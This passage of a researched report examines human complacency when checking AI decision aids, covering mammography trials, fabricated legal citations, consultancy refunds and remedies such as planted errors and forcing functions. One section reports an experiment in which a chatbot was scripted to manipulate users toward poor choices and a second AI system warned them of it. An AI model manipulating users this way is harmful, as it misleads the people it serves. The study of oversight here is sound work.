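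### The MASAI trial

A trial that follows every patient avoids this gap because it counts bad outcomes whether or not anyone reports a mistake. The MASAI trial did this for breast screening in Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on a risk score and marked suspicious findings.

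The latest results cover interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 93 women), according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

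ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* calls this a 12 percent reduction. But chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cancers, and the researchers had set out to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening by more than an acceptable margin. It passed that test.

Other results were more clearly favourable. Standard screening detected 73.8 percent of cancers, and AI-supported screening detected significantly more. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, according to epocrates. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

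These results are good evidence that radiologists using this system would not miss many more cancers overall. They are particularly reassuring because Gommers's eye-tracking study had found that radiologists searched less of the breast when they had AI. But the trial did not measure checking, and it changed the number of readers as well as giving them marks and scores, so it cannot show how the marks alone affected the radiologists' attention.

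AI-supported screening can also have a good overall result and still lead to errors that standard screening would have avoided. Suppose that two radiologists working without AI would have caught 10 of the 82 cancers that appeared after AI-supported screening. There could still be 11 fewer such cancers than after standard screening if AI-supported screening caught 21 that standard screening would have missed. The figures could equally be 30 and 41. Each woman went through only one kind of screening, so the totals don't show which figures are right.

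GPS may likewise prevent far more groundings than it causes, even though the officers of the *Royal Majesty* would probably have noticed their drift sooner if they had been navigating by Loran-C.

To look for complacency in the MASAI trial, researchers could ask other radiologists to reread the original mammograms of the women with interval cancers, mixed with those of healthy women. They could then count the visible tumours that the AI system had not marked. Radiologists also miss visible tumours when they work without AI, so the researchers would need to do the same for the standard group. More of these tumours in the AI group would suggest that the missing marks had influenced the radiologists, although some of the difference could come from having one reader instead of two.

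## What does complacency cost economically?

Complacency costs money when uncaught errors cost more than the reduced checking saves. The costs include worse decisions, rework, refunds, fines and legal fees. Experiments have measured some of these costs, and courts and governments have put a monetary value on individual errors, but there is no sound estimate of the total.

### Immediate savings and delayed losses

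Suppose the housing office's language model summarises a thousand letters and gets 20 of them wrong, and each uncaught error costs £500. Clerks who read every letter would catch 18 of the errors, and their time would cost £5,000. If they read none, the errors cost £10,000, but the net cost of their complacency is only £4,000, because checking would have prevented £9,000 of damage and cost £5,000.

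The queue gets shorter within weeks, but faulty summaries lead to complaints and emergency repairs over the following months, and nobody may make the connection. The office never hears about some of the damage, because a tenant gives up or pays for the repair. A manager who looks only at the first few weeks will think the clerks have become more productive.

Errors in published work can also go unnoticed for a long time. The consultancy EY withdrew a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes the year after publishing it, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. Researchers at GPTZero, which makes software that detects AI-written text, had found that more than 70 percent of the report's 27 citations were invented or incorrect. By then a newspaper had used the report in a story.

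### Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters

If people check a more accurate aid less, a firm could pay for a better aid and get worse decisions. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School described this possibility in a simple model. A recruiter can accept an AI system's recommendation without effort, or put in effort that always leads to the right decision. Suppose the effort is worthwhile to the recruiter only if the recommendation has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. With an aid that is wrong 25 percent of the time, the recruiter works on every application and gets them all right. If the firm replaces it with an aid that is wrong 15 percent of the time, the recruiter accepts every recommendation and gets only 85 percent right.

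Like the housing clerk who bears little of the loss, this recruiter is behaving sensibly. The firm loses only if it values accuracy more than the recruiter does. The result also depends on how good people are at the task. If the recruiter could reach only 80 percent accuracy even with effort, the better aid would lead to better decisions.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters through a website for freelancers. Each assessed 44 applications for a software job and decided whether the applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters clicked buttons to open parts of each application, and the website recorded their clicks and time. They earned their usual hourly rate, averaging $40.25,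 plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without an aid or with one of three aids, which were right more than 99 percent, about 85 percent and about 75 percent of the time. He told the recruiters how accurate their aid was. They assessed four applications alone and then eight with their aid, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figures for time, clicks and correct decisions with an aid are the unaided average plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effect.

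| Aid | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% |
| More than 99% accurate | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% |

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the 75 percent aid spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent aid. But recruiters with the 85 percent aid took about as long as those with no aid, so the result is better described as the weaker aid making people work longer than as the better aid making them slack. The differences in clicks were small and not statistically significant.

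The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters made better decisions with the weaker aid, but they were right just one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). He had also preregistered a second measure, a ten-point score that gave recruiters more credit for being confident when they were right. Recruiters with the weaker aid scored about 0.2 points higher, which was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

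These averages also allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters rejected right and wrong recommendations. Those with the 85 percent aid seem to have rejected about half of its wrong recommendations and a fifth of its right ones. Those with the 75 percent aid seem to have rejected nearly all of its wrong recommendations, but also about three in ten of its right ones. This would fit Dell'Acqua's theory that people are more alert to the errors of a weaker aid. However, the estimate may be some way off, because people who were right only 72 percent of the time without an aid are unlikely to have caught nearly every error.

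Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker aid's benefit. The weaker aid raised their accuracy by about three points, compared with less than half a point for the others. Experienced recruiters gained less than the others from the nearly perfect aid, presumably because they overruled it more often. Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker aid, but its benefit was about the same in the first 16 scored applications as in the last 16.

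Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the recruiters read that the better aid had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have affected the recruiters' effort as much as the percentages did.

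Collins's most important objection is economic. The better aid would have been right 85 percent of the time on its own, but the recruiters using it were right only 74 percent of the time. In this task, a firm that complacently accepted all of the aid's recommendations would make about 106 more right decisions per thousand applications and pay for no recruiters' time. Replacing the better aid with the weaker one instead would add about $128 in recruiters' time per thousand applications and yield ten more right decisions, if the one-point difference in accuracy is real.

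This doesn't mean that firms should generally stop checking, because the recruiters had little information about each applicant and one narrow question to answer. Dell'Acqua notes that applicants can tailor their CVs to get past an algorithm, which is one reason to keep a person involved. One unlawful rejection could also cost more than a hundred wasted interviews.

### Later evidence from office work

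The recruiter experiment is best treated as early evidence, although the HBS AI Institute included it in a 2026 look back at its "foundational research". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a later field experiment with management consultants. According to the figures that Le and Kunz quote, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more work, 25.1 percent faster and at 40 percent higher quality. But on a task chosen because the AI system was likely to get it wrong, consultants who used it were right less often than those who didn't.

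The consultants' results show how large the gains from an aid can be, and a firm has to weigh those gains against the errors. The results can't confirm Dell'Acqua's theory, because the researchers did not compare a more reliable aid with a less reliable one. A better test would give professionals aids that differ in accuracy but are described identically, pay the professionals by results, and let them discover the accuracy for themselves. It should also count how many of each aid's errors they catch.

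### Fabricated citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and a lawyer who cites one without checking it may face a financial penalty. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI and doesn't consider the cases a major problem.

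These figures can't show how often lawyers fail to check. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database does not cover fake citations that no court has addressed, and it includes many people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, many of whom may not have known how to verify a citation. Of the 587 cases involving lawyers, 158 had a recorded sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

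The largest sum in those 158 cases was about $110,000, in a dispute over a family winery in Oregon. A woman had sued her brothers for $12 million, and her lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the judge permanently dismissed her claim. The total was a $15,500 penalty plus $94,704.38 in costs and fees, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026).

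The costs and fees are a better measure of the waste than the penalty, because they reflect work that the other side's lawyers had to do, while the penalty only moves money from one party to another. The lost $12 million claim does not measure the damage either, since the woman might have lost anyway.

The case involved more than inattention. The judge found that after the other side pointed out the fake citations, one of the lawyers attempted a cover-up by removing them and refiling the argument. The judge also thought the client had probably used the AI system herself.

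In a trademark case in New York, a lawyer submitted a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had run it through AI review three times but never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that his client lost by default and that he had to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who reported the errors. The judge found that he either knew the citations were unsound or consciously avoided finding out, which is closer to deliberate reliance than to a lapse.

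A New Mexico lawyer gave a different explanation after filing a murder appeal that contained invented police testimony. He called the filing an honest mistake and said he had expected ChatGPT to produce "a bulletproof summary", according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. If so, he made the unjustified assumption described in the aviation reporting system's definition of complacency. The court fined him $5,000 and said he lacked remorse.

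Each of these cases shows that an error went uncaught, but judges have to infer the lawyer's state of mind from testimony and conduct, much of it from after the error was found. The size of a penalty is no guide to state of mind either, because courts also punish what lawyers do afterward. One American appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

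### Refunds for consultancy reports

In 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of a A$440,000 fee to the Australian government. Deloitte's 237-page report on automated welfare penalties cited academic papers that did not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a judge. A university researcher spotted the errors, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The first error he noticed was a nonexistent book attributed to a colleague, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, and the government said the report's recommendations had not changed.

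A year later, Western Australia demanded a full refund of A$166,000 for a Deloitte report on merging three universities. The state also suspended the firm from most government contracts for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Deloitte had not yet paid the refund, and the suspension could cost it more. The government also ordered the firm to redo the report after "internet sleuths" found errors in it, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026).

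The report contained false references and large arithmetic errors. One scenario listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but gave a total of A$399 million instead of A$659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. These discrepancies are not losses, and nobody has shown that they caused the state to spend more. Deloitte said that its conclusions were unaffected. It had disclosed using AI for research, summaries and proofreading, so the wrong totals may have been a human mistake that nobody caught.

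### Why there is no total

The total of known penalties is a precise but misleading measure of what complacency costs. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis that put recorded fines and other monetary sanctions at more than $1.15 million. That total omits the uncompensated time that judges and opposing lawyers spent on fake citations, and the cost of undetected errors. It also includes penalties that don't reflect complacency, namely those for lying to the court and for errors by people who could not have recognised them.

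To estimate what complacency costs, a researcher would need to know how many errors the required amount of checking would have caught, what those errors cost, and how much time people saved by not checking. Firms may have records of the time, but nobody has records of errors that went unnoticed.

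## What makes people check again?

People check a decision aid more when they have a specific reason to expect an error, when they must answer for the accuracy of the result, and when checking is quick. General advice to be careful has had much less effect. Most experiments lasted a single session, so it is seldom clear how long a remedy's effect lasts. Some remedies also make people reject more good advice.

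### Practice, instructions and a second crew member

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, but the Berlin students checked more thoroughly after practice in which the aid failed.

Skitka describes an experiment that she published with Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt in 2000, which tested three other remedies. It used the same kind of simulated flight as the 1999 study, with an aid that did not report six events and gave six wrong instructions. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also had to verify the instructions, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

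Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to the number of errors. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to mention and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions, or 54 percent. If two people checked independently, each had a 54 percent chance of accepting a wrong instruction, and either could stop the other, the pair would follow only 29 percent of wrong instructions.

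The co-pilots may have been too busy to help, because each also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. People also tend to try less hard when they share responsibility. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. Two people who reached their conclusions separately might do better than these crews, but the crew experiment did not test that.

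The on-screen reminder and the order to verify did not help either. Only the lesson about errors had an effect. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for those who only had to verify and 3.84 for those who could verify but did not have to. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because users remember it when they see a wrong instruction but not when an instruction is missing.

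Training about automation bias may not work for professionals. In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a similar study of airline crews in a flight simulator, in which neither the training nor prompts to verify had any effect. All the pilots flew in pairs, so the study could not directly compare crews with individuals. But the crews made the errors that researchers had seen in pilots flying alone, and some again remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared.

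### Warnings and confidence displays that vary with the case

The word "Verify" appeared beside both correct and incorrect instructions, so it didn't help students decide which ones to doubt. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a more informative display in 2006. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with an aid that diagnosed icing and suggested a response. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence level.

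Pilots who saw the aid's confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The stall count covered approaches where the aid was right and where it was wrong, so it reflects any harm from rejecting good advice. The study does not show that the pilots looked at more instruments, and they may just have been more willing to change their minds.

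People can use information about reliability sensibly when they are shown it. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine was failing. For each of 18 decisions, the students read how often each source was right. They generally sided with the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulated flights came from failing to check the gauges, not from discounting them. But these students had nothing else to do, and the researchers told them that the sources disagreed. The Berlin students who opened every reading and still followed the aid had to notice the contradiction themselves.

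A warning also works better if it appears only when there is something to worry about. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them towards poor choices, such as a lower-rated hotel. People with no protection followed 71.7 percent of these recommendations. A second AI system that displayed a warning whenever it detected manipulation reduced this to 53.7 percent. A briefing beforehand did not significantly reduce it.

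The chatbot was manipulating people, which is different from making ordinary mistakes. The researchers also scored only bad recommendations, so nobody knows whether the warnings would have discouraged people from following good ones. False warnings are a real possibility, because the second system agreed with the script only about 80 percent of the time during the study, down from 92 percent when the researchers selected it.

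Confident errors are a bigger problem for confidence displays. If an aid gives a wrong diagnosis a high confidence rating, the display gives the user a reason not to check it. Even accurate confidence figures may not help much. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing people an AI model's confidence brought their trust closer to the model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. A person who knows that a recommendation is doubtful still needs a way to find a better answer.

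### Planted errors

An organisation can keep people expecting errors by planting some in the aid's output and recording who catches them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags that screeners check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planted errors for people who supervise AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves. An employer could respond to a missed error by giving the person a break, a different task or retraining.

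Research on visual search suggests why planting errors might work. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching simulated baggage images missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. In a later study, short periods of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. These participants had no decision aid. Mitchell and colleagues do not report testing whether planted errors help people catch more of an AI system's real errors, and no recent trial seems to have measured this.

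Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring whether people check. If a housing office's model is right 99.5 percent of the time, a clerk has to process about 2,000 summaries to encounter ten real errors, and nobody knows which summaries contain them. The office could plant ten errors in a week. A clerk who reads every letter and notices nine errors in ten has only about a 1 percent chance of missing four or more of the planted errors, compared with about 90 percent for a clerk who reads half the letters just as carefully. Ten planted errors would distinguish the two clerks fairly well.

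A clerk who bears only £50 of the loss from each uncaught error gains little by checking a model that is 98 percent reliable, so it could take many planted errors to change the clerk's behaviour. If missing a planted error also cost the clerk £50, the office would have to plant errors in about 9 percent of summaries to make checking worthwhile. The office would also have to remove all missed planted errors before they reached a tenant's file.

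Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. If they do, workers have a reason to get good at spotting planted errors instead of real ones. If the planted errors are all wrong dates, clerks will learn to check dates and may still miss a complaint the model left out.

### Accountability for accuracy

Accountability can give people a reason to check, depending on what they are accountable for. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different parts of their performance in a simulated flight. Students who were accountable for accuracy, or for their overall performance, made fewer omission and commission errors. Making students accountable for responding quickly did not reduce these errors. An employer who measures clerks by the number of files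 they complete may therefore make them feel accountable without giving them a reason to check.

The effect may be weaker among professionals, who already feel responsible for their work. In the 1998 study of pilots who received a false engine-fire message, the researchers tried to make some of the pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. However, careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that the feeling caused the checking. The same problem affects the link between felt accountability and complacency in Le and Kunz's studies of AI-assisted service work.

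Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, and ensuring that whoever approves an AI system's work does not benefit from its approval. These proposals follow from the 2000 experiment but have not been tested in this form. They would also reduce output, since staff who check more will complete fewer files. The experiment tested accountability over a single session, so it cannot show whether people stay careful once reviews of their work become routine.

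### Explanations that make errors cheap to spot

An explanation can reduce the effort of checking if it lets people spot an error more easily than they could work out the answer themselves. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted route that changed colour when it crossed a wall did this almost perfectly. A list of turns did not, because participants still had to trace the route themselves.

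Many explanations from AI systems are more like the list of turns, or worse. A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong. *Who Does What?* cites a study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

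In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made realistic decisions about tutoring, with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When participants saw only the AI system's answer and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online workers 76 percent. People who saw no suggestions did significantly better on these questions. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on overreliance, so pointing to the relevant material is not enough if the reader still has to judge what it means.

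The best form of explanation depends on the error. Suppose the housing office's model links each sentence of a summary to the passage in the tenant's letter that it is meant to summarize. A clerk could quickly spot an invented detail because the linked passage would not support it. But the links would not reveal that a complaint about the heating was missing, since the summary would contain no sentence to link. The office could instead shade the parts of the letter that the summary does not cover. The clerk would then need only seconds to read the one shaded paragraph, about a broken boiler.

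An explanation that makes errors obvious should keep working for as long as people look at it, because it does not depend on their staying worried about the aid. The maze experiments were too short to confirm this. People might also stop looking at the explanations if the aid were right 99 percent of the time instead of 80.

### Selective routing of doubtful cases

An organisation can also make checking easier by sending only doubtful cases to a person and accepting the rest with little or no review. Experts may prefer this. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check how an AI system had marked students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other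 approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases. The study examined participants' experiences and did not compare how many marking errors each approach caught.

Routing can save money even if it lets more errors through. Suppose the office's model gets 20 of 1,000 summaries wrong and marks 150 as doubtful, including 14 of the wrong ones. As before, reading a letter costs £5, a clerk who reads it catches nine errors in ten, and an uncaught error costs £500.

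| Policy | Cost of reading | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every letter | £5,000 | 2 | £6,000 |
| Read only the 150 doubtful cases | £750 | 7.4 | £4,450 |
| Read none | £0 | 20 | £10,000 |

The savings depend on how well the model identifies its own errors. If the 150 doubtful cases included only five of the 20 errors, routing would cost £8,500 in total, and the office would do better to read every letter.

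Two AI systems of almost equal accuracy can need considerably different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's cases and 29.6 percent of the second's, probably because the second system's uncertainty estimates better predicted its mistakes. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference in staff time.

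The largest test comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in 2025, reports on more than 460,000 women in Germany. The AI system tagged some mammograms as normal and could show these one after another for faster reading. It also alerted radiologists if they had passed over something it had rated highly suspicious. Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, and radiologists recalled a similar share of women for further tests in both groups.

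The comparison is complicated because the radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use the AI-supported software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI-supported software, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because this made it easier to discuss difficult cases with colleagues. The researchers had to change their analysis to allow for this. The higher detection rate is encouraging, but it does not show how many cancers radiologists missed among the mammograms tagged as normal, where complacency would cause harm.

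An organisation that sends reviewers only the doubtful cases will not notice if the aid starts making mistakes in cases where its confidence is high. It could reduce this risk by mixing in a random sample of the high-confidence cases, without telling reviewers which are which.

Some decision aids withhold advice on doubtful cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) suggests that this might make people who consider themselves experts more willing to accept the remaining advice, and make others less willing. Greater willingness would be a drawback for a person who already checks too little, unless the aid had withheld most of its wrong advice.

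### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A person who has to record a decision before seeing the aid's recommendation cannot use the recommendation to avoid thinking about the case. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others, which made people wait for the recommendation or ask to see it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, than when they were simply shown an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the most effective designs. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others, who may need the help more.

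*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance. This may have happened in the *AI Watchdog* experiment, where some participants had to write a reply to each warning. They followed about as much of the chatbot's bad advice as people who received no warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so a modest benefit is possible, but the extra work did not produce a large one.

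Deciding first also does not stop people from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, which pathologists in Rosbach's study did in about 7 percent of cases. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared doctors who received AI advice after making their own diagnosis with doctors who used it while they were working. Both groups were substantially more accurate than without AI, though doctors sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI system's wrong one. If using the AI system throughout can work too, an organisation should test whether deciding first is worth the extra time in its own work.

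A milder approach is to offer several options, so that the user has to choose among them. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. The physicians chose how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give in up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One case came without advice. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

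| Advice from the AI system | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three treatments to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid, although the researchers had expected the opposite. None of the three kinds of advice significantly changed their performance compared with working unaided.

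When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different dose. These choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. One physician wrote that the AI system "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". Physicians shown a list seem to have focused on the list instead, and some found several conflicting options confusing. But the single recommendation still drew physicians towards the exact treatment it named about as much when that treatment was poor as when it was good.

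### Returning the task to the user

An organisation can have people do the whole task themselves from time to time, instead of changing the order of a single decision. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996, in a flight simulation like the one from 1993. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. After 40 minutes, some participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then handed it back. Others did so only if they had been missing too many of the system's failures. A third group left the system on throughout.

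All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. In the 40 minutes after the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken over the task detected significantly more failures than the participants who had not. Nobody knows whether this benefit would last a working day. The manual work also increased participants' workload, because they had three tasks to do by hand instead of two. Returning the task only to people who are monitoring badly would limit this extra work, but it requires a way to measure their monitoring.

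Manual work might also preserve the skill that checking requires. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or workload may explain the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, reminding them to check the AI would not restore it. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their work without AI.

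### When more checking means rejecting good advice

A remedy can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may have made them more reluctant to admit doubt.

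For an aid that is usually right, even a small increase in misplaced suspicion can do more harm than good. Suppose that a decision has two possible answers, and that a remedy increases the share of wrong recommendations people reject by *a* percentage points and the share of right ones they reject by *b* points. Accuracy improves only if

(1 − r) × a > r × b

where r is the aid's reliability. With an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, *a* must be more than 19 times *b*. If a remedy raises rejection of wrong advice from 40 to 70 percent, it prevents 1.5 errors per hundred cases. If it also makes people reject an extra 2 percent of the right advice, it causes 1.9 errors per hundred, and the organisation would be better off without it.

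Judging a remedy by its effect on overall accuracy assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is usually much worse than recalling a healthy patient, so a remedy that reduces overall accuracy may still be worthwhile. An organisation can judge this only if it knows how often each kind of error occurs.

Researchers often report how people respond to correct advice or to wrong advice, but not both. Skitka's crew experiment counted responses only to missing and wrong instructions, so the lesson that reduced commission errors may also have made students ignore some correct instructions, undetected. The *AI Watchdog* experiment has the same gap. Fogliato's and Sivaraman's groups compared responses to good and poor advice, as did Beck and colleagues in their study of emissions figures. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sets out a useful standard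 for such experiments, with separate counts of how often people follow right advice, override right advice, follow wrong advice and override wrong advice.

The best remedy may also differ between users. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites evidence that experts tend to discount advice even when it is better than their own judgement, while novices tend to follow poor advice. Professional forecasters, for example, lost accuracy because they gave an algorithm too little weight. Making such people more suspicious would worsen their decisions. But even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study often accepted wrong suggestions, so an organisation cannot choose a remedy by job title alone. It would have to measure how often its staff accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, before and after introducing the remedy.
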